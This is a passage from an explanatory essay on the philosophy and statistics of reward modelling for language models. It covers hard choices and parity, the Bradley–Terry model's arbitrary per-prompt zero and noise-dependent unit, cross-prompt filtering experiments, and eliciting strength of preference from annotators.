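4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream would then beat the sorbet, which contradicts step 3. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good.

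If the cream makes too little difference to notice, you can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better. The argument only requires that someone can reasonably reach the verdict in step 3, even if not everyone does.

No set of scores fits these verdicts. If "neither is better" means an equal score, the sorbet must have the same score as both the plain pie and the pie with cream. The two pies then have equal scores, although one is better. The same can happen with a language model's answers. Suppose an annotator compares a frank comment on a beginner's poem with a kind one and prefers neither. Correcting a spelling mistake in the frank comment improves it, but probably doesn't settle the choice. A reward model must still give each of the three comments a score.

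### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One explanation is that a complete ranking exists but we don't know it. The philosopher Paul Forrester has defended this view. If it is right, a single exact scale of value exists, but people may be unable to find it, because more comparisons won't reveal a difference that no annotator can detect.

Chang replies that people have authority over some of these questions. You can hardly fail to know, give or take a small error, whether sorbet or pie tastes better to you now, or whether a week of severe pain would hurt you more than a year of moderate headaches. The reply works best for taste, where it is hard to see what the hidden fact could be. It is weaker for a choice of career, where much depends on how things turn out, and Chang reaches those cases partly by extrapolation.

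In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), John Broome holds instead that these cases are only vague. In a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple, pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours in between, the question has no definite answer. Broome treats a vague word as a bundle of precise versions, called *sharpenings*, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Under some sharpenings of "better", the pie is better than the sorbet, and under others it is worse. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because it is not definitely true that neither dessert is better.

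Broome used to rely on a general principle about vague comparisons, but now accepts that it has counterexamples. The newer argument uses a sequence of choices. Suppose Sartre's student can leave for Britain today by a fairly safe route, but decides to stay. Tomorrow only a dangerous route is open, and he takes it, though he could have had the safe one. If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either journey, both choices were permissible, and the values involved gave him no more reason to stay on the second day than on the first. If the comparison is vague, it comes in degrees, so the case for leaving rather than staying is weaker for the dangerous route than it was for the safe one, which gives the student at least some protection against the bad result.

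On Broome's view there are many exact scales of value, one for each sharpening. They rank options the same way in clear cases and differently in hard ones, and none is the correct one. A reward model with a single output amounts to one sharpening, and people's judgements don't single it out.

Chang rejects both explanations. If it were merely indeterminate which career is better, tossing a coin would always be a reasonable way to choose, but it seems not to be. Chang proposes instead that the options are *on a par*, meaning that they can be compared, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The difference between them has a size but favours neither option. Two student essays might both deserve a B without being equally good, because one is original but badly developed and the other is solid but unoriginal.

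The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Chang's argument that such things are comparable at all. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that a small step along the line cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Arguments by many small steps can mislead, as in the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and several philosophers have disputed this one.

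If parity exists, values do not work like lengths or weights, where one is always more than, less than or equal to another. Chang thinks parity seems puzzling only to people who assume that they do. Any two real numbers are also related in one of these three ways. Parity differs from equality between numbers in another way, because it is not transitive. The plain pie is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the creamy pie, but the creamy pie is better than the plain one.

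Philosophers have not settled why some values are hard to compare, but most of their explanations imply that a reward function cannot measure value exactly in these cases. If the difficulty comes from vagueness, parity or incomparability, the last of which the philosopher Joseph Raz defended, then no single exact scale covers the hard cases. Such a scale could still exist if the difficulty is only that we don't know how the values compare.

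### What a forced choice records

Annotators who must choose between two responses will pick one even if they have no preference. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. The same booking for Lisbon could have been made by someone who preferred it all along, someone who found neither city better and picked one arbitrarily, or someone who formed a preference only after thinking it over.

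Suppose 100 people must choose between each pair of three desserts: sorbet, plain pie, and pie with cream. They split evenly between the sorbet and each pie, but 95 of them choose the pie with cream over the plain pie. The Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward, cannot reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood fit puts the sorbet's reward halfway between those of the two pies. It therefore predicts a preference for the pie with cream over the sorbet that people didn't show (66% instead of 50%) and understates their preference for it over the plain pie (79% instead of 95%).

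### Priorities about the whole rule

Comparisons can also miss values that a person holds without hesitation. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges decision rules by several *priorities*. Each priority ranks complete rules from best to worst and has its own authority for that person. If the rule decides which group of people a runaway trolley will spare, the priorities might be to save as many people as possible, protect one's family, and keep any group from bearing more than its fair share of the harm. The last is a kind of proportionality, which nobody can apply to one case without knowing what the rule does in the others.

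Consider a rule that gives each of two equally valuable goods to either Ann or Ben, and a person who wants them to get one each. When asked who should get the first good, the person would pick Ann if Ben gets the second, and Ben if Ann does, but the person isn't told who gets the second. The reasons for Ann and for Ben are exactly equal and cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that a priority of this kind does not show up in the answers, provided the person gives no special weight to any particular way of filling in the rest of the rule. Apart from how noisy they are, the answers could equally have come from someone without the priority, so even unlimited comparisons would not reveal it.

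Suppose Ann is the person's sister, and the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Only the family priority affects the answers, so an algorithm that learns from them gives both goods to Ann. By the person's weights, giving Ann both goods scores 0.1, while giving each recipient one scores 0.95.

Proportionality disappears in the same way if Ann and Ben should get equal shares. If their target shares differ, it affects the person's answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose Ann should get 60% and Ben 40%, and we penalise a rule by the squared distance of each share from its target. Giving them one good each has a penalty of 0.02, giving both to Ann 0.32, and giving both to Ben 0.72. Choosing Ann for the first good lowers the penalty by 0.70 if Ben gets the second, while choosing Ben lowers it by 0.30 if Ann gets the second. A person who averages over the two possibilities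 will favour Ann for the first good, and again for the second. An algorithm that takes each answer at face value will give Ann both goods, although the person thinks one each is much better.

Flanigan and Si work mostly with simple allocation problems, but their results also apply to language models, with prompts as the cases and responses as the decisions. An annotator might want stories about doctors to feature women as often as men. No comparison between two stories can express that wish, and no reward that scores each story separately can represent it. The wish also violates independence, because the annotator prefers an even mixture of the two kinds of story to either kind alone. Numbers could still represent the annotator's values, but they would have to be assigned to whole policies rather than single responses.

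### Letting people say they are torn

A person can also be torn between priorities that do apply to a single case. Most people would struggle to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. They would also struggle to choose whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but only because they don't care. To distinguish these cases, Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each option separately. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are large and close together. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, which may be zero in both cases.

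This model also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Suppose a person counts as torn when the weights of the reasons on each side differ by less than a quarter of their total. If each side weighs 0.40, raising one to 0.45 leaves a difference of 0.05 out of 0.85, so the person is still torn.

People seem to experience this. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people chose who should receive a kidney. One participant was torn between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of their three choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which can also come from thinking aloud, so these figures may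 overstate how often people were torn.

Flanigan and Si then used simulated people to test what happens when someone who is torn or indifferent has to choose anyway. Each decision had five candidates, described by five features, and each simulated person had hidden weights for the features. A learning algorithm selected informative pairs for the person to compare and modeled the answers using the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model when they had a clear view, but settled undecided cases in one of three other ways. The table shows the value lost by following the learned weights, as a share of the value at stake, averaged over 40 random sets of true weights.

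| How people settled undecided cases | Loss in a typical decision | Loss in the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choosing the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the error was negligible when the simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model throughout. Forcing a choice therefore did little harm in ordinary cases but a lot in the worst ones. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward may well lead it towards the worst cases, so the small average losses are not very reassuring.

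In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the algorithm's total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100, on a scale where the maximum is 2. An algorithm that forced choices had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as it assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons on the two sides nearly balance or that both are weak, and few sets of weights make that true. Letting people say which of the two they felt made almost no difference. The advantage over forced choice disappeared only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

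Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people reported indecision accurately, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid effort. The benefit might also be smaller if the algorithm did not choose its own questions. Better estimates of the weights also do not show that a person whose priorities conflict has a preference. Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum of the priorities to measure errors, but they explicitly do not claim that the person most prefers the rule with the highest sum.

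### Optimising several objectives

Wang argues that a system with several explicit objectives cannot recognise hard choices by itself, and calls this the *identification problem*. One common design combines the objectives into a weighted sum, as self-driving cars do with safety, comfort and progress. Each option then gets a single number, so any two options are either ranked or tied, and the system cannot represent them as incomparable.

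Other systems look for *Pareto optimal* options, those that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Such a system might keep both Lisbon and Barcelona, one for its prices and the other for its architecture. But if pleasure is one of the objectives, preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, even though the choice between them isn't hard. Pareto optimality doesn't show that options are equally good either. For someone who likes fruit, a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto optimal, whether the person finds them equally good, finds them incomparable or clearly prefers one.

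Wang regards a language model's statement that a choice is hard as a prediction of what people would say, and points out that the model's training has already combined several aims into one reward. Choosing at random is no better a sign of a hard choice, since a system may also do this when it is uncertain or the options are equal. The argument is convincing for systems that maximise one number or stop at listing the Pareto-optimal options, but it does not cover every design. Wang suggests keeping several reward functions with different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree.

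This problem would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics. Wang imagines experts who are all certain that no precise weighting of fairness against efficiency is correct. A system that needs a precise weighting cannot represent their view.

### Acting on an exchange rate

One could object that every action involves a trade-off and so implies a rate of exchange between values, even if the person acting says the values cannot be compared. Driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 40 saves some time but adds some risk. Wang describes a possible rule for allocating donated livers that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Whoever adopts that rule has decided how much urgency a given distance is worth. Refusing to name a rate doesn't avoid the trade-off, since the liver has to go to someone.

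But a single choice doesn't establish an exchange rate. The driver's speed shows at most that the time saved seemed worth that much risk on that occasion. Several choices may not fit any rate. In Broome's version of Sartre's example, the student chose staying over the safe route, then chose the dangerous route over staying. No fixed rate produces both choices, because the safe route is better than the dangerous one. He ended up with a route worse than the one he had turned down, which is a good reason to settle on a rate and keep to it, but many different rates would have prevented this.

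A machine with fixed weights trades values against each other at a definite rate, but that does not show that the rate is correct. Engineers tune the weights in a self-driving car until it performs well in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Researchers who simulated hundreds of liver allocation policies charted the trade-offs between deaths, distance and regional inequality, then left the choice to policymakers without claiming to have found the right rate.

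Changing the penalty for distance can change which patient gets the liver, so the rate is not a harmless convention like the choice of the metre as a unit of length.

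## What kind of scale does a fitted reward model have?

The gaps between a reward model's scores come from how consistently annotators choose one response over another. The odds at which they would accept a gamble can't set the gaps, because annotators compare definite responses. If they pick one response over another 95 times in 100, the fitted scores will be far apart, and if they pick it 55 times in 100, the scores will be close together. This assumes that a response chosen more consistently is better by a larger margin, which can be wrong, since nearly everyone may agree about a trivial difference. The size of the gaps also depends on assumptions about why people are inconsistent.

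### From noisy judgements to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed this approach in the 1920s. In his 1952 talk *The Measurement of Value*, he illustrated it with people judging which of two handwriting samples is better. The same sample strikes the same person differently on different occasions. Thurstone assumed that these impressions follow a bell curve, and took its mean as the sample's scale value.

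In modern notation, a person's impression of response a is r(a) + ε(a), where r(a) is its score and ε(a) is random noise. The person picks a over b when the impression of a is higher, which happens when ε(b) − ε(a) is less than r(a) − r(b). The chance of this depends only on the difference in scores:

P(a over b) = F(r(a) − r(b))

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the scores are equal. Its exact shape depends on the noise. If the noise is normal, F is the cumulative normal curve and the model is Thurstone's.

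The Bradley–Terry model comes from a different kind of noise, which follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. Write A for exp(r(a)) and B for exp(r(b)). With Gumbel noise, the chance that the impression of a falls below a level t is exp(−A·exp(−t)). If we replace each impression t with s = exp(−t), the higher impression becomes the smaller s, and s behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate, A for one response and B for the other. The chance that the event with rate A happens first is A/(A + B), so

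P(a over b) = A/(A + B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Under the logistic curve, a score difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 4 means 98%.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The paper also gives a rationale for each kind of noise: the noise will be roughly normal if an impression is the average of many small sensations, and often roughly Gumbel if it is the strongest of many. Nobody has shown that either account describes an annotator reading two answers about a medical symptom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, attributes the Bradley–Terry model's usefulness to its simple training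 loss, not to an ability to capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

### A separate zero for every prompt

The loss is the quantity that training makes small. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it is

loss = −log P(y⁺ over y⁻) = log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the pairs.

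Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change the loss, because the constant appears in both r(x, y⁺) and r(x, y⁻) and cancels in the difference. The constant can be different for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a medical question score 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt score 8 and 7. Adding 10 to both medical scores gives 13 and 11, which fits the annotators' choices just as well but ranks both medical answers above both poems instead of below them. The comparisons contain no evidence for either ranking, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

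*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) notes that the best-fitting reward function is unique only if we already know the reward of one reference action. For a language model, this means fixing the score of one response to each prompt. Without those fixed scores, the fitted rewards are like altitudes that each town measures from its own town hall. They show which of two houses in a town is higher, and by how much, but not which of two towns is higher.

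The lack of a fixed zero does no harm in ordinary training. A policy chooses responses but not prompts, so adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt changes every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential shaping similarly changes step-by-step rewards without changing the best policy. The added term does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to pick the best tenth of a large collection of answers to different prompts.

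### Noise as the unit

Suppose the true values of the responses are u(a) and u(b), in some unit, and the noise has scale s. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends on (u(a) − u(b))/s. Only this ratio affects people's choices, so the fitted difference in scores is

r(a) − r(b) = (u(a) − u(b))/s

If the annotators' noise halves, every fitted difference doubles even though the responses are the same, because each fitted unit now represents half as much value. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 unit. Annotators with a noise scale of 1 choose it 73% of the time, and the fitted difference is 1. If they are better rested and their noise scale falls to 0.5, they choose it 88% of the time and the fitted difference is 2.

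Thurstone said that we may choose the mean of any one sample as the zero and the spread of people's impressions of it as the unit. In the same talk, he described a study in which a student named Eggan gave five groups the same pairs of nationalities but asked each group a different question. One group chose which they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages differed considerably, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone thought the wording probably had a large effect on the spread of impressions and little effect on the order. If so, each question gave essentially the same order but a different unit.

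The unit also affects training, because the algorithm maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so more consistent annotators produce a policy that moves further unless the developer adjusts for it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has a similar dependence. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), its main setting, β, corresponds to the weight of the penalty divided by the scale of the annotators' noise.

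An arbitrary unit is harmless if it is the same everywhere, but annotators differ in how noisy their choices are. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each annotator a factor that multiplies all the differences in reward. The factor is large for careful annotators, near zero for careless ones, and negative for those who tend to pick the worse response. Their algorithm learns the factors and the rewards together, but it needs an assumption that fixes part of the factor in advance. Otherwise we could double every factor and halve every reward without changing the predicted choices. The model also assumes that everyone has the same underlying rewards, so it doesn't cover annotators who disagree about what is good.

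Noise can also vary between prompts. Each prompt then has its own unit as well as its own zero, and a difference of 2 on one prompt may represent less value than a difference of 1 on another. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why annotators might split evenly. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, such as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle, dangerous error. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses nearly equal scores in both cases. More votes don't help tell the cases apart, because a small difference judged with little noise can produce the same percentages as a large difference judged with a lot of noise.

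The most serious case is noise that varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. In an example from Xing, A is the best response, B is second and C is last, with equal gaps between them. Annotators find B and C easy to compare but A hard to compare with either. This might happen if C is a copy of B with an obvious mistake, and A has a completely different structure. Suppose they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A.

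This happens because, when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times, and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. If annotators had never compared B with C, the fit would have put A first. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that when no set of scores reproduces people's choice rates, training finds the scores that come closest, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to show people.

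### The choice of curve

Developers also have to choose the curve F. Suppose annotators choose the middle of three responses over the worst in 73.1% of comparisons, and the best over the middle in 98.2%. Using F, we can work back from each percentage to a difference in scores.

| Comparison | Choice rate | Difference under the logistic curve | Difference under the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
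| Middle over worst | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Best over middle | 98.2% | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| Ratio of the differences | | 4 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

The individual differences are smaller under the normal curve partly because it uses a different unit, which doesn't matter. But the ratio of two differences also differs between the two curves, and a change of unit can't explain that. An interval scale is supposed to fix this ratio.

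This disagreement can reverse a decision. Suppose a risky policy gives the best response with probability p and the worst response otherwise, while a safe policy always gives the middle response. Their expected scores are equal when p is the lower step divided by the sum of both steps. That is 1/5, or 20%, under the logistic curve, and 0.62/2.71, or about 23%, under the normal curve. If p is 21%, the risky policy scores higher under the logistic curve, but the safe policy scores higher under the normal curve.

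Ordinary data would hardly reveal whether the logistic or the normal curve is right. Under the logistic curve, annotators would choose the worst response over the best about 7 times in 1,000, compared with about 3 times under the normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues likewise remark that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Larger mismatches can do more damage. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports experiments in which most of the standard algorithms did significantly worse when they assumed a logistic curve but the preferences followed a linear one.

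### A test of the interval reading

The Bradley–Terry model makes a prediction that people's choices can contradict. Under the model, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). The difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, and exponentials turn sums into products, so

odds(a over b) × odds(b over c) = odds(a over c)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people choose a over b at odds of 3 to 1 and b over c at 2 to 1, they must choose a over c at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good derived the model from this condition in 1955. Equivalently, the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around any closed loop, such as from a to b to c and back to a. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when this is true of every loop in the comparisons. If the comparisons also link all the responses, the scores are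 unique up to an added constant.

The dessert example from the discussion of forced choices fails this test. People split evenly between the sorbet and each pie, so they should also have split evenly between the two pies, but they chose the pie with cream 19 times out of 20.

Failing the test does not show that there is no scale of value. Suppose all annotators agree on the values of three responses, spaced 1 unit apart, but half the annotators are careful and half are careless, with noise scales of 0.5 and 2. The combined group chooses the middle response over the worst, and the best over the middle, at odds of about 3 to 1 each. The condition then requires odds of about 9 to 1 for the best over the worst, but the group's odds are only about 6 to 1. The annotators all share the same interval scale of value, and the test fails only because their noise varies.

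Most preference data can't be used for this test, because the condition concerns probabilities and a single label records only one choice. If one annotator picks a over b, the true odds might be 2 to 1 or 200 to 1. Even a cycle of labels, with a over b, b over c and c over a, doesn't contradict the model, which allows for occasional choices against the scores. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable* (2016) gives a fast test of the condition, but the test starts from a probability for every pair. If a prompt has only two responses, there is no loop to check, so whatever the choice rate, some pair of scores will fit it.

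A proper test needs many votes on each of at least three linked pairs. In the 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 example, even 100 votes on each pair would leave a margin of error of more than a factor of two on the comparison with 6 to 1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that in practice annotators compare only a limited number of responses, each with few others. In other fields too, statisticians nearly always assume that a single scale fits, as *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes, even though violations occur, such as persistent cycles among American basketball teams.

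Xing ran a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test scored whole models instead of single answers, so there were enough repeated votes to run it. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave at least 4.2% unexplained less than 1% of the time.

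A single scale fits these votes closely but not exactly. The cause of the misfit is unclear, because combining votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles. The close fit is reassuring about models' average scores, but less so about scores for individual answers, where differences in how hard pairs are to judge don't average out.

Data can also pass the test for reasons that have nothing to do with people's values. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens automatically if a developer creates each pair by independently drawing the "chosen" response from one source and the "rejected" response from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does. If a strong model supplies the chosen responses and opens with a certain greeting eight times as often as the weak model supplying the rejected ones,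 the greeting gets a high score even if it is useless.

A deeper problem, even when the choices come from people, is that the same choice probabilities are compatible with more than one scale of value. The derivation above assumed that impressions of every response are equally noisy. Hamilton and colleagues describe another derivation in which impressions follow an exponential distribution, so better responses also produce more variable impressions. If the mean impressions of responses a and b are A and B, people choose a over b with probability A/(A + B), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. In this derivation, the natural measure of value is A rather than its logarithm, r(a).

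If three responses have fitted scores of 0, 1 and 5, then on the first account the difference in value between the top two is four times the difference between the bottom two. On the second account, the values are about 1, 2.7 and 148, so the top difference is about 85 times the bottom one. Both accounts predict the same choice rates for every pair, so no number of comparisons can show which is right. A violation of the odds condition can therefore refute the interval reading of reward scores, but meeting the condition supports that reading only if we also assume that the noise is equal for all responses.

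### Choosing between answers to different prompts

Developers often use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a collection that covers many prompts. This compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much this matters. They scored a collection of responses with each reward model, kept the top 30%, and averaged the ratings that people had given those responses. They separately measured how well each model ranked responses to the same prompt.

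In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The training set had 5,239 prompts with four responses each. The error in a model's scores for one prompt consists of the error in the differences between the four scores and the error in their mean. One version of the training used both parts. Another left out the mean, so only differences within a prompt counted, as in Bradley–Terry training. A third used the means but shuffled them between prompts. The versions were otherwise the same. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

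| Reward model size | Pairs ranked correctly within prompts, with and without means | Gain in rating of kept responses from correct means, over no means | Gain over shuffled means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% and 74.2% | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% and 76.1% | 0.118 | 0.111 |

The version trained without means was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt but worse at choosing between prompts. A standard benchmark only measures rankings within prompts, so anyone using one to select a model for choosing between prompts would have picked the wrong version. On a second dataset, the larger model trained with correct means also beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 0.18 points.

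The other experiment changed only c(x). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six published reward models and 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, they generated 12 extra responses and subtracted the average score of those 12 from the score of each original response. This did not change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Before the subtraction, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. In the worst case, the subtraction replaced half of the kept responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65.

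So the prompt-level part of the scores contained useful information. This is surprising for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, because their training loss did not reward getting that part right. Yet two of them lost the most when it was removed. The information may come from using a single network to score all prompts, since a feature that raises the score of a good answer to one prompt will often raise scores on others too.

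Such a by-product does not measure how good the answers are across prompts. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, people's ratings showed almost no consistent variation between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. The practical benefit of the subtraction is also uncertain. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with and without it, they could not detect a difference in the results.

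### Which statements about scores are meaningful

A statement about reward scores is meaningful if it stays true when we add a constant to all the scores for a prompt or change the unit. The comparisons alone don't support every statement we could make using the scores.

| Statement | Is it meaningful? |
|---|---|
| This response scores higher than that one, for the same prompt | Yes |
| This difference is twice that one, for the same prompt | Yes, if the curve is right and the noise is equal for all responses |
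| This difference on one prompt is larger than that difference on another | Only if the noise is also the same on both prompts |
| This policy has a higher average reward than that one, on the same prompts | Only under the same conditions |
| This response to one prompt scores higher than that response to another | No |
| This response is twice as good as that one | No |

Averages over prompts are the most important case, because training maximises them. When two policies are compared on the same prompts, the constants cancel, but the units can still affect which policy has the higher average. Suppose policy P scores 2 points higher than policy Q on one prompt, and Q scores 3 points higher than P on another. Q's average is half a point higher. If annotators had been half as noisy on the first prompt, P's lead there would have been 4 points, and P's average would have been half a point higher,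 even with the same responses from both policies. The units don't affect the ranking if one policy's responses are at least as good as the other's on every prompt, but most real changes to a policy make some responses better and others worse.

Ratios of scores are meaningless even on a single prompt, because the zero is arbitrary. The odds of people choosing one response over another are meaningful, but odds of 3 to 1 mean that people choose the first response three times as often, which doesn't imply that it has three times the value.

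Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, such as keeping every response that scores above 5, assumes that the scores have a common zero. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, cut-offs that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

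## Can strength of preference be measured directly?

We could ask people how strong their preferences are instead of inferring it from how consistently they choose. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a system's true objective may depend on the strength of people's preferences, which comparisons don't record. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method is guaranteed to find the best model without this information. They collected it by asking people how much they would pay for a better response.

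### Same choices, different best models

Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts. Policy P gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and policy Q writes the better cover letter. A company that runs a medical service thinks the better medical answer is worth ten times as much as the better letter, so it prefers P. A company that sells a writing tool thinks the reverse, so it prefers Q. The two companies agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would label every pair the same way. An algorithm given only those labels must treat both companies alike, and whichever policy it picks is wrong for one of them. More comparisons can't help, because the companies would agree on those too.

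Whitfill and Slocum also prove how much a reward function has to tell us. Two reward functions represent the same preferences between policies exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The constant b(x) sets a separate zero for each prompt x, which is harmless. The factor a must be the same for all prompts, so choosing between policies requires a single unit of value.

The theorem covers labels that record only which response is better. The Bradley–Terry model also uses how consistently people choose, but Whitfill and Slocum object that two pairs of responses can produce the same choice rates and differ enormously in importance. In one pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both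 pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would score the two improvements as equally large.

These trade-offs come up in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The algorithm had improved on some prompts at the expense of others, without any data on which mattered more.

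### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience. For each pair of responses, the labellers picked the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They gave over 25,000 judgements and reported that stating an amount made each label take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

Two examples suggest that the sums reflect strength of preference. One labeller preferred a full answer about common data structures to a response that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and gave that preference a high value, 6.34. A pair of accurate descriptions of the nuclear family got only 0.13.

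Whitfill and Slocum trained a reward model on these labels by minimising the squared error between the stated sum and the difference in reward between the two responses. On held-out pairs, the squared error was 55.92% lower than for a model trained only on which response was better. They take this as evidence that the sums contain information about strength of preference.

The comparison favours the one model trained on the sums, because the sums are also the standard for judging both models. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to keep its predictions close to the average when it has little information, and this alone can lower the error a lot. Suppose two models' predictions both have a correlation of 0.3 with the sums. If the first model's predictions vary as much as the sums do, and the second's are shrunk towards the average by the amount that minimises squared error, the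 second model's squared error is 35% lower, even though it is no better at identifying which improvements matter.

In a better test, Whitfill and Slocum checked both methods against judgements that neither had trained on. They took pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which policy they preferred overall. Training on the sums favoured the labeller's preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the labeller liked the policy favoured by the sums at least as much as the alternative in 92% of them, against 33% for the policy favoured by choices. These figures add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that stated sums help with trade-offs. However, Whitfill and Slocum tried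 several versions of the set-up and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller.

They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model served as the true scale of value. They trained one language model on the exact differences in reward and another only on the signs of those differences. The first reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second after 14,000. This shows how much strength of preference would help if people could report it perfectly.

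With the real labels, the gains were smaller.

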